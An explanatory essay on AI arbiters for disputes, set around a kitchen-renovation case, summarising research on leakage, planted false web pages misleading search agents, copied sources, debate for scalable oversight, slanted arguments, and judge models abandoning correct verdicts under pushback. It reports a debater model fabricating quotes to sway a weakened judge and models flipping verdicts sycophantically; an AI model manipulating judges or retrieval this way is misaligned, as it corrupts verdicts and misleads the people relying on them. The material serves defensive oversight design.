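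Language models can get better at choosing which claims to check. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the most successful receivers in their games had checked each kind of claim, and roughly how much checking they had done. Grok then spent up to 19 percent less on checks, and its estimates were no less accurate.

### Keeping a party away from its own score

An audit works only if the owner can't sway the assessor. If the assessor first reads the owner's persuasive account of a ruined kitchen, the same slant may affect both the award and the fine. Using one language model as both arbiter and auditor would create this risk.

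Della Penna's rule for avoiding it, settlement factorization, concerns paid advisers, such as a company that recommends a plan for moving a computer system and may then carry it out. The client should use the company's report when choosing a plan, but should base the company's payment on a label (a recorded result or assessment) that the report can't directly influence. The label could come from hidden tests of the new system, a later audit or other people's reports.

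Truthful advice remains the best choice if

margin > *D* + 2*Lε*

The margin is how much more an adviser expects to be paid for truthful advice than for the best-paying alternative, when a clean label determines the payment. *D* is the most the adviser could gain, apart from the payment, by steering the decision. *L* limits how much the payment can depend on the label. If the payment is always between $0 and $100, *L* is 100.

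The last symbol, *ε*, measures leakage as the largest difference in the probability of any result between the actual label and the clean one. For example, if a plan's clean label would be "successful" 60 percent of the time but its actual label is "successful" 65 percent of the time, *ε* is at least 0.05. The factor of 2 is needed because leakage can lower the expected payment for truthful advice by *Lε* and raise the expected payment for slanted advice by the same amount. Della Penna proves that no smaller factor is safe in every case.

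Suppose truthful advice earns $30 more than slanted advice, *L* is 100 and *ε* is 0.05. Leakage then reduces the margin by $10, so the adviser still does better by telling the truth if *D* is less than $20. A plumber with no interest in the result easily meets this condition. The service could pay the plumber to predict the cause of the damp, then compare the prediction with what a different tradesperson finds behind the wall.

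The owner's position is very different because the owner's *D* is the money in dispute. Exaggerating the repair cost can gain $1,500, so the payments would have to be more than 75 times larger to outweigh that gain. They would then range over more than $7,500, which is over three times the $2,500 cost of the repair. Someone would have to fund the rewards, or the owner would have to risk penalties of that size, which again raises the problem of people who can't pay. Scaling the payments with the claim wouldn't help, because a larger claim also raises *D*.

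Larger payments also can't make up for too much leakage, because multiplying the payments multiplies both the reward for truth and the possible reward for influencing the label. If *ε* were 0.15, leakage would use up the entire $30 margin. Random audits can help if they use the clean label and the party can't affect its chance of being audited. Auditing half of the cases would cut *ε* from 0.15 to 0.075, leaving $15 of the margin to set against *D*.

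Separate prompts to the same model don't guarantee a clean label. As Della Penna notes, the two calls can share biases, and evaluators tend to favour text they wrote. A service could give the assessor only the address and a list of items to price, and withhold the owner's account and the amount claimed. That would reduce leakage for the repair, but *D* would still be $1,500. For the worktop, the service would have no clean label, because the only evidence of the agreement comes from the two people whose honesty it would be scoring.

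## Does looking things up protect the arbiter?

An arbiter with a search tool can check some claims in seconds at almost no cost. Retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database for a model to read before it answers, can give the arbiter information that neither party chose to submit. But it helps only with facts that have been recorded, and sometimes one of the parties made the record.

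| Claim in the kitchen dispute | What a search might find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A solid worktop would have cost $1,000." | Shop prices for that month | Whether this kitchen needs an unusual size |
| "The socket is too close to the sink." | The local building standard | The actual distance |
| "The cupboards arrived two weeks late." | The supplier's delivery record, if the supplier shares it | Who caused the delay |
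| "I never agreed to laminate." | Nothing | Whether the owner agreed |

Prices can still provide indirect evidence about the last claim. If the contract price is too low to cover a solid worktop, the builder's story of a discount for laminate becomes more plausible, though the builder may have bid too low.

### From an account to a verdict

A slanted account can affect every step of a typical fact-checking system, which splits the account into single claims, writes search queries, fetches pages, ranks them, judges each claim against the top-ranked pages and combines the results.

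Splitting a compound claim into parts protects against one kind of slant. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a compound claim, a model may overlook that it contradicts the third. But splitting also produces claims that no outside source can verify, a problem that *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports for one widely used method. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) filters out such claims before searching. In arbitration, that could hide the central issue. A report that all nine of the owner's checkable claims are true may not mention that the tenth, about the worktop, was filtered out before the search. Splitting also can't restore what the owner left out, such as the request to move the sink.

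The queries may then copy the party's wording or assume that the party is right. Xiao and Yu tested the effect of such an assumption in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). Ten models searched small collections of fictional documents for answers known to the researchers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was 41 percentage points less likely to find any document that contradicted the suggestion, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 found contradicting documents as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Claude Opus 5's accuracy did not fall.

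Plain wording can hurt a party too. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that informal claims often failed to match formal scientific articles because the two shared few keywords. An owner who writes that a shelf "sags" may not find a building standard that calls it "deflection", while a builder who knows the term will.

Ranking matters because models often stop reading after a few pages. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one clearly increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, only one showed a detectable order effect. The search test was restrictive, since the models had three tool calls and saw only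 nine words of each document before opening it. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but chose it in 43 percent of the trials where it didn't.

At the judging step, the correct verdict on the worktop is "not enough evidence", and models are bad at giving that verdict. AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have judged, has labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in AVeriTeC's second competition scored above 0.1 on those two labels. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models gave a verdict on the truth of about 90 percent of claims, often when the search had returned nothing relevant.

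Accurate pages can also mislead. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

The last step is to combine the verdicts. The system in *CREDENCE* gives a compound claim the verdict that most of its parts received. Under that rule, an owner could get a claim containing a false statement accepted by adding enough true but trivial ones. An arbiter should instead identify the facts the claim legally depends on and check whether there is evidence for each.

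### Right about the prices, believed about the worktop

If the owner correctly states the price, the building standard and the delivery date, the arbiter may be more inclined to believe the owner about the worktop.

This is reasonable if parties who are honest on one point tend to be honest on others. Suppose honest parties get 95 percent of checkable points right and dishonest ones 60 percent, independently for each point. Three correct points then multiply the odds that the party is honest by (95/60)³, or about four. But this evidence, like confident wording, loses its value once dishonest parties adapt. An owner who knows that the arbiter will look up prices has a strong reason to get them right.

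Fact-checking may therefore make a strategic party more credible on the claims that nobody can check. No experiment seems to have measured how much confirming some of a party's claims makes a model more likely to accept its unchecked ones. An operator can reduce the risk by having the arbiter list the unchecked claims separately and give its reasons for accepting each.

### Which source does a model believe?

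An early test suggested that signs of reliability had little effect on which sources models favored. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They paired a real web passage supporting "yes" with one supporting "no" and counted how often the model's answer matched each passage. Edits that made a passage more obviously relevant to the question helped it considerably. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either didn't help or did harm. But the passages came without web addresses or publication dates, so the models often had no information about who had published them.

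Models do take a claim's named source into account. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and things, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

Repetition overturned that ranking. When one social media user's statement appeared twice, every model ranked it above the government's, and the probabilities shifted by about 30 percentage points on average. Naming two users above a single copy of the statement shifted the probabilities by only about 6 points, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of supporters. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. These models answered without reasoning first, so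 the results may not apply to the best current models.

### One convenient page

Some newer search agents (models that choose their own searches) still give too much weight to a directly stated answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested them on 100 questions, such as which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single page stated the answer, so the agent had to work it out from records such as delivery logs and certificates. Two separate sets of records led to it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking page that stated a wrong answer, and left all the records in place.

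| Model | Correct, records only | Correct, one false page added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record every time, but it searched less once it had seen the false page, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When it received all the records at once, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the false page. Its main difficulty was therefore gathering the evidence rather than understanding it, which fits Xiao and Yu's finding about result order. Making the false page look like an official audit report instead of a trade review didn't increase its influence, but making it look like an anonymous forum post reduced it.

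The setup favours the false page because it is the only source that states an answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a plain, truthful report, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. In the kitchen dispute, a builder's web page stating that all projects finished on time that spring could outweigh a supplier's delivery log, unless someone writes down what the log shows.

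*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to real search results. The page misled GPT-4.1-mini in 97 percent of misinformation tests when the system ran a single search, and in 77 percent when the model followed a longer research procedure. Other models did far better. Across all five kinds of risk in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went wrong in under 5 percent of tests when it could choose its own searches. Allowing GPT-4.1-mini more searches hardly helped, because it stopped early, but forcing it to run nine searches instead of three cut its overall failure rate from 50 to 37 percent.

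Sources with a stake in the outcome already reach people through AI search. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close congressional races. In 19 responses, about half the total, ChatGPT cited sites that looked like local newspapers but promoted one party's candidates. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR's test doesn't show what ChatGPT would have answered without these sites.

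### Many pages, one source

A false claim looks stronger when several pages repeat it. Copying is common even when no one intends to deceive. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales found that at least 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because newspapers share agency stories or have the same owner.

The next experiment tested whether models treat copies as independent support. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they had no prior knowledge to use. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

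| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that all come from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models counted copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. The model had accepted a single report 64 percent of the time, and three copies of one report should count about as much as one, but with the note it rejected everything, including true claims. It also accepted all the false claims when the three reports were worded differently, though rewording is easy and doesn't make reports independent.

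### What the defences cost

The simplest remedy for copying is to show the arbiter one page from each group of copies. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, this reduced the share of copied lies that models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. But their text-matching program found none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A second program, which checks whether a later article adds new names or figures, caught 81 to 91 percent of those, but only 17 percent of the pairs in which real news outlets had drawn on the same source. Neither program can detect when two people agree on a false story and write it up separately.

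An operator might therefore require support from two independent sources, but this rule can reject honest parties' true claims. When 80 percent of the true claims in the simulation came from a single source, the rule accepted only 22 percent of true claims. It still accepted over 40 percent of the copied lies because the program missed some copies.

The arbiter could also discount pages tied to a party. If a search turns up the owner's angry online review, it shouldn't count as independent evidence against the builder. But ties are hard to trace: NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites that ChatGPT cited, and an arbitration service would rarely investigate as thoroughly. A strict rule would also exclude useful material, such as a price list on the builder's own site that predates the dispute.

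Excluding anything published after the dispute began would stop a party from creating support for its case, but many pages have no reliable date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) found a trustworthy publication date for only 40 percent of 5,565 pieces of web evidence from AVeriTeC. When they kept only evidence that clearly existed before the claim, 54 percent of claims lost all their evidence, and a model's accuracy fell by about 6 points. About half of that drop came from losing the benefit of hindsight.

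Search engines' date filters don't solve this. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) used one to exclude later pages, but Lu and Setiawan found that 4.1 percent of its evidence still came from after the claim. A date rule can also exclude honest evidence, such as a manufacturer's recall of the cupboard hinges. It may be better to mark late pages for closer scrutiny and use a strict cut-off only for prices and standards, because the arbiter needs the ones that applied when the parties signed the contract.

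Neutral queries take less effort. The model that writes them could receive only the disputed question, such as what a solid worktop of that size cost in March, without either party's answer. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that this would help some models a great deal. Searching once in each party's words may add less, because Wan and colleagues found that affirmative and negative versions of a question returned many of the same pages. Telling a model to look for opposing evidence isn't reliable, because in some of Xiao and Yu's trials models opened more of that evidence but became less accurate.

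General warnings also do little. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites had little effect, while having another model filter the results roughly halved the failures. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, though the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the false page would look like.

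Finally, the operator can show both parties what the search found. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes how a model may choose between conflicting documents without telling the reader that they conflict, and present the result as ordinary fact. A builder who sees the pages can point out that one is the owner's own review, or explain in a sentence what the delivery log shows. The plain, truthful report succeeded in *DRNOISE*, which suggests that such a sentence could matter a lot, though nobody seems to have tested this with real parties. Sharing the results takes time and shows each party which claims the arbiter failed to check. The operator should therefore collect full accounts from both parties before releasing any results, so that neither can adjust its story to fit them.

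### People the web has never heard of

Most homeowners and many small builders have left little trace online, so a search for them may return nothing. Models tend to disbelieve a claim when a search finds nothing. Without a supporting report, the four models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted almost no claims about invented people, whether true or false.

Lu and Setiawan found something similar when they replaced the names in real claims with placeholders and asked a model to judge the claims without evidence. The share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42 to 13 percent. They say this is because the model could no longer recall how the story had ended. The placeholders also made some claims read strangely, so the model might do better on a claim about an unknown person with an ordinary name.

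A business with little presence online can also end up being judged largely on other people's descriptions of it. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) studied how AI agents gather information about businesses. When an agent reached a dead end on a company's website, it answered anyway about 99 percent of the time. Sources other than the business supplied 22 percent of the answer when agents could easily read its site, and 42 percent when they could not. An arbiter that looks up a small builder with a badly made website might therefore find mainly complaints from past customers.

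An operator could avoid much of this harm by letting the arbiter search for prices, standards and product records but not for the parties themselves. The arbiter would lose some relevant information, such as a builder's record of court judgments. The other party could still submit that record, and the builder would have a chance to answer it.

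## Do cross-questioning and corroboration expose a slanted account?

The owner and the builder can tell the arbiter what they said to each other, which it can't find out by searching. If the arbiter only reads their submissions, it learns what each of them chose to mention. If it also asks questions, a party that left something out has to disclose it, lie about it or avoid answering.

### Questioning both sides about the kitchen

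A written procedure could have four steps:

1. The arbiter lists the facts that the award depends on and that the two accounts leave open. For example, the owner gives the length of the delay but not its cause.
2. It puts the same neutral questions to both parties in separate conversations.
3. It shows each party the other's answers, without revealing which side it favours. Each may respond once and attach documents.
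4. It decides in a fresh conversation, after listing which facts the parties agree on, which they dispute and which nobody has explained.

Suppose the builder also scratched the hall floor during the kitchen job, and both parties have agreed to blame the delivery company so that its insurer will pay. The table shows how the second step might go.

| Question to both | Owner's answer | Builder's answer | What the arbiter learns |
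|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone ask for changes after work began? | "Nothing important." | "The owner had me move the sink." | The delay may not be the builder's fault. |
| Did the price change before you signed, and why? | "It came down by $800." | "It came down by $800 because we switched to laminate." | The builder's story about the worktop gains some support. |
| How many repair quotes did you get? | "One." | "None." | Nothing, although the owner got four. |
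| Who scratched the hall floor? | "The delivery company." | "The delivery company." | Something false, which both sides confirm. |

The first question exposes the omission because the builder knows about the sink and gains by mentioning it. The question about quotes fails because the builder doesn't know about the other three. The question about the floor fails because the procedure relies on the parties having conflicting interests, and here they want the same thing.

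The question about the price works only if the owner doesn't see why it matters, so the arbiter should collect both sets of answers before sharing either. An owner who had read the builder's answer could say that the $800 was a discount for paying early.

The Book of Daniel contains an old example of questioning witnesses separately. Two elders accuse Susanna of adultery, and Daniel asks each one alone which tree he saw her under. They name different trees because they had agreed on the lie but not on its details.

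In the story of Susanna, two elders questioned separately were caught lying because they named different trees, but a better-prepared pair would have agreed on one. A party can now have a language model predict the arbiter's questions and rehearse the answers. If a liar can give every answer an honest party would give, and loses nothing by doing so, the proof that words alone can't create an incentive to be honest still applies. Questions help when people make mistakes, dislike telling a direct lie or give answers that someone can check.

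### Do models ask for what is missing?

There is little direct evidence on whether a model would start such questioning unprompted. The debate experiments below either gave the judge a fixed turn for questions or didn't let it ask any, so they didn't test this.

Models tend to miss gaps where text has been deleted or records are partial, so an operator should make listing the open facts a required step.

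### Two debaters or one adviser

Researchers have studied the related problem of how a judge can get the truth from experts who know more than it does. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, while in consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debaters with a single adviser, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and the adviser could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. A program marked the quotes that matched the text. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

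| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers, who had no opponent to answer them, made the judges less accurate.

Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters after each round. When they had only one adviser, their most common mistake was failing to get the key quotes from an adviser defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2023, that many errors with a single adviser occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story knows which passages the other side is avoiding, but the judge has to guess.

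This favours giving the builder a full chance to reply over relying on the arbiter's questions. But both debaters had read the whole story. In a real dispute, each side may know things the other doesn't, as with the owner's three unseen quotes, so the arbiter's questions might matter more.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with model judges on nine sets of questions. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine, but the adviser was wrong half the time, which made it easy to beat. Debate was clearly better than no help only where the judge couldn't see the source article, and even there it didn't help the weakest judge. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, the judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

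Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. An arbiter should therefore ask for the complete message thread instead of relying on the parts each side quotes.

The debates also depended on the quote checker. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one debater routinely fabricated quotes and easily swayed a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened. The worktop conversation left no text to check, so either side can invent a quote from it.

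### When the judge already has the facts

Newer experiments mostly test judges that can see the evidence or already know much of the subject. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic to the solver's defence raised the judge's score in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally.

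The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and in preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions had no significant benefit. For the kitchen, this suggests a single round of replies, with an instruction to check each reply against the file.

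In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another group questioned a single adviser, and its accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. With only 80 to 90 people in each group, the final gap of nine points could be due to chance.

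The results for model judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models probably knew many of the facts from training, but an arbiter can't have learned that way what happened in a particular kitchen. The story experiments are therefore closer to such a dispute, provided the parties have documents to quote.

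### Slanted debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a slanted style can still mislead a judge who hears both sides. They used four detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each opened with the facts that suited its case, and neither could invent evidence.

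The researchers then rewrote one side's later arguments by adding jargon, using logical fallacies, repeatedly returning to an early point as the standard for judging everything else, or adding another reason to make the argument longer. Adding a reason changed the content as well as the style. They also kept a version of each story without these changes.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the slanted rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the rewriting from one side to the other would therefore change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

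Only 30 percent of the people who had read a slanted debate could identify the slanted side when asked afterwards. Those who identified it chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. This doesn't prove that telling a judge to focus on physical evidence would help, but that would be easy to test.

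The results for model judges can't show how often slanting sways models, because Liu and colleagues used six models to select the debates. They kept a slanted version only if it moved at least one model towards the slanted side and none away from it, and otherwise generated another. Even random changes of verdict would eventually produce debates that passed this filter. The selection may also have made the human figure too high, since debates that sway models may be unusually persuasive to people too.

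The differences between the models are more informative, because all six read the same debates. For each model, 32 of the 64 slanted debates were slanted toward a side it had not already favoured. GPT-5.4 switched to the slanted side in 23 of its 32 debates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4. Each model judged each debate only once, so some of these switches may be noise.

### The danger of a tentative finding

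Suppose the arbiter tells both parties that it is inclined to reject the owner's claim for the worktop, and invites comments. This seems fair, since the owner might point out a mistake, but the party who disagrees with the arbiter has the most reason to reply.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether the way an opposing answer is presented affects how often a model adopts it. The study used multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. It showed one model the other's reasoning, either as a user's reply to the model's own answer or in a side-by-side comparison of both answers. On average, the eight models tested adopted the opposing answer 56.1 percent of the time after a reply and 43.6 percent of the time in the comparison. Only GPT-4o mini adopted it less often after a reply.

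A flat assertion worked even better than reasons. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", or whichever letter applied, the models gave in 84.5 percent of the time and abandoned 75.7 percent of their correct answers. A more formal message that gave only the opposing answer succeeded 24.1 percent of the time, but it also told the model to consider its own earlier analysis, which may explain much of the difference.

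The models did change wrong answers more readily than right ones. Whether replies improve an arbiter's accuracy therefore depends on how often its first finding is right. Let *q* be the share of first findings that are right, *c* the share of right findings it abandons after a reply, and *w* the share of wrong findings it corrects. If the losing party always replies, accuracy improves only if

(1 − *q*) × *w* > *q* × *c*

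With a fully reasoned reply, *c* was 45.2 percent and *w* was 66.4 percent, so such replies help only if fewer than about 60 percent of first findings are right. At those rates, an arbiter that started out right 80 percent of the time would fall to 57 percent after reasoned replies. It would fall to 38 percent after flat assertions, and to 66 percent if it compared the answers side by side.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger for easy cases, because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, are also old.

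Newer models still give way under pushback. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models made judgments, such as whether a text was toxic or written by AI, then faced up to ten rounds of pushback. The scripted challenges were mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

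The paper's main reported result is that verdicts flipped 25 to 71 percent of the time under scripted pushback. That range matches the averages for different tasks with two possible verdicts when the script used the false claim about reviewers. It is not the range between models or the usual effect of a challenge. Under the three milder scripts, about 80 percent of verdicts did not change. After a single challenge, GPT-5 changed its verdict 32 percent of the time on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 percent. But when another model adapted its arguments over ten rounds, only about half of all verdicts stayed the same.

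Where the right answer was known, 56 to 63 percent of the flips under scripted pushback went from right to wrong, as did 70 percent under the adaptive persuader, so both kinds of pushback made the judges less accurate. This doesn't necessarily mean that bad arguments were more effective than good ones, because a judge that starts out right 60 percent of the time and flips at random will also make 60 percent of its flips from right to wrong.

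The items were deliberately difficult. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, scripted pushback changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, while the adaptive persuader was just as effective as on the difficult items.

Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2 percent of its verdicts under trivial changes such as repetition, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44 percent under sustained pressure. Testing an arbiter by rerunning its cases wouldn't reveal this weakness. Disagreement among the nine models before any pushback was a better warning sign. An operator could run a claim past several models and send it to a human if they disagree.

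Parties still need a way to correct mistakes. The arbiter can show them its list of agreed and disputed facts, as in the third step of the questioning procedure, without revealing which side it favors. If a party has to respond to a draft, the operator can put the response and the other side's case into a new conversation that omits the draft. Kim and Khashabi similarly advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as a comparison in a new session.

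### What a second witness adds

If three independent reviewers really had disagreed with a verdict, that would be a good reason to reconsider it. Such support is stronger when the reviewers are more independent.

Suppose the arbiter considers it equally likely that the owner did or didn't agree to laminate. A witness says that the owner agreed. Witnesses like this one say so 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. The odds of an agreement rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. A second, independent witness of the same quality who also says the owner agreed raises the odds to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94.

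If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 0.8, because the repetition would occur whether the first witness was right or wrong. Many real witnesses fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the chance that the second witness simply repeats the first. The second statement then multiplies the odds by

[*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*)] / [*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*)]

| Chance that the second witness repeats the first | Second statement multiplies the odds by | Probability after both |
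|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 94% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% |

Even a modest chance that the second witness is repeating the first removes much of the second account's value. An arbiter should therefore ask how each witness knows. For example, a builder's assistant who describes a conversation in the kitchen adds new evidence if the assistant heard it, but not if the builder recounted it afterwards.

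A genuine, independent document supports one account over another only if it is more likely to exist when that account is true. Suppose a builder says the owner agreed to a laminate worktop, and the owner says the builder substituted it without telling them. The supplier's invoice for the laminate doesn't help settle the dispute, because it would exist either way. An estimate showing $800 off for laminate, sent by the builder before the owner signed, would be much better evidence because it is more likely to exist if the builder's story is true.

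Agreement among several arbiters is also weaker evidence if they make the same errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent when panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. Seven-member panels of mixed models did not have to agree, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the different models may not explain the whole improvement.

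### People whose dealings leave no record

Requiring corroboration for every disputed claim would encourage people to confirm spoken agreements by text. But, like a two-source rule for web pages, it would also reject some honest people's claims, such as those of a homeowner who hired a cousin or a builder who agrees to changes aloud while working.

The same arithmetic shows when missing support should count against a claim. Suppose a large firm confirms 90 percent of its real agreements in writing, and 5 percent of false claims about agreements have some record that appears to support them. Finding no record then multiplies the odds that the agreement existed by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. If the odds were even before, the probability that it existed drops from 50 percent to about 10 percent.

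Suppose instead that two neighbours record only 10 percent of their real agreements, and that 2 percent of false claims of an agreement appear to have a supporting record. Finding no record multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and the probability falls to 48 percent. A fixed rule requiring corroboration would reject both claims, although the missing record is strong evidence against the first and almost no evidence against the second.

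Legal systems usually require corroboration only in particular kinds of case. The US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, to convict someone of treason. Scots law generally requires corroboration in criminal cases, where a wrongful conviction is especially serious. The Civil Evidence (Scotland) Act 1988 abolished the general requirement in civil cases, so a civil court can accept a fact on the word of one witness if it finds that evidence convincing.

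French law relies more on written proof, which Article 1359 of the Civil Code requires for agreements above a set value, long 1,500 euros. Article 1360 lifts the requirement if a practical or moral obstacle kept someone from getting a document, or if people don't customarily write down that kind of agreement. A moral obstacle might be a close family tie that would make asking for a signature insulting.

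An arbitration service could borrow that approach by asking both parties how they normally confirmed changes to the work. If the owner and the builder confirmed every other change by text, the lack of a message about laminate would count against the builder. If they agreed on changes only by talking, the missing message would be weak evidence, and the arbiter would still have to decide whom to believe.
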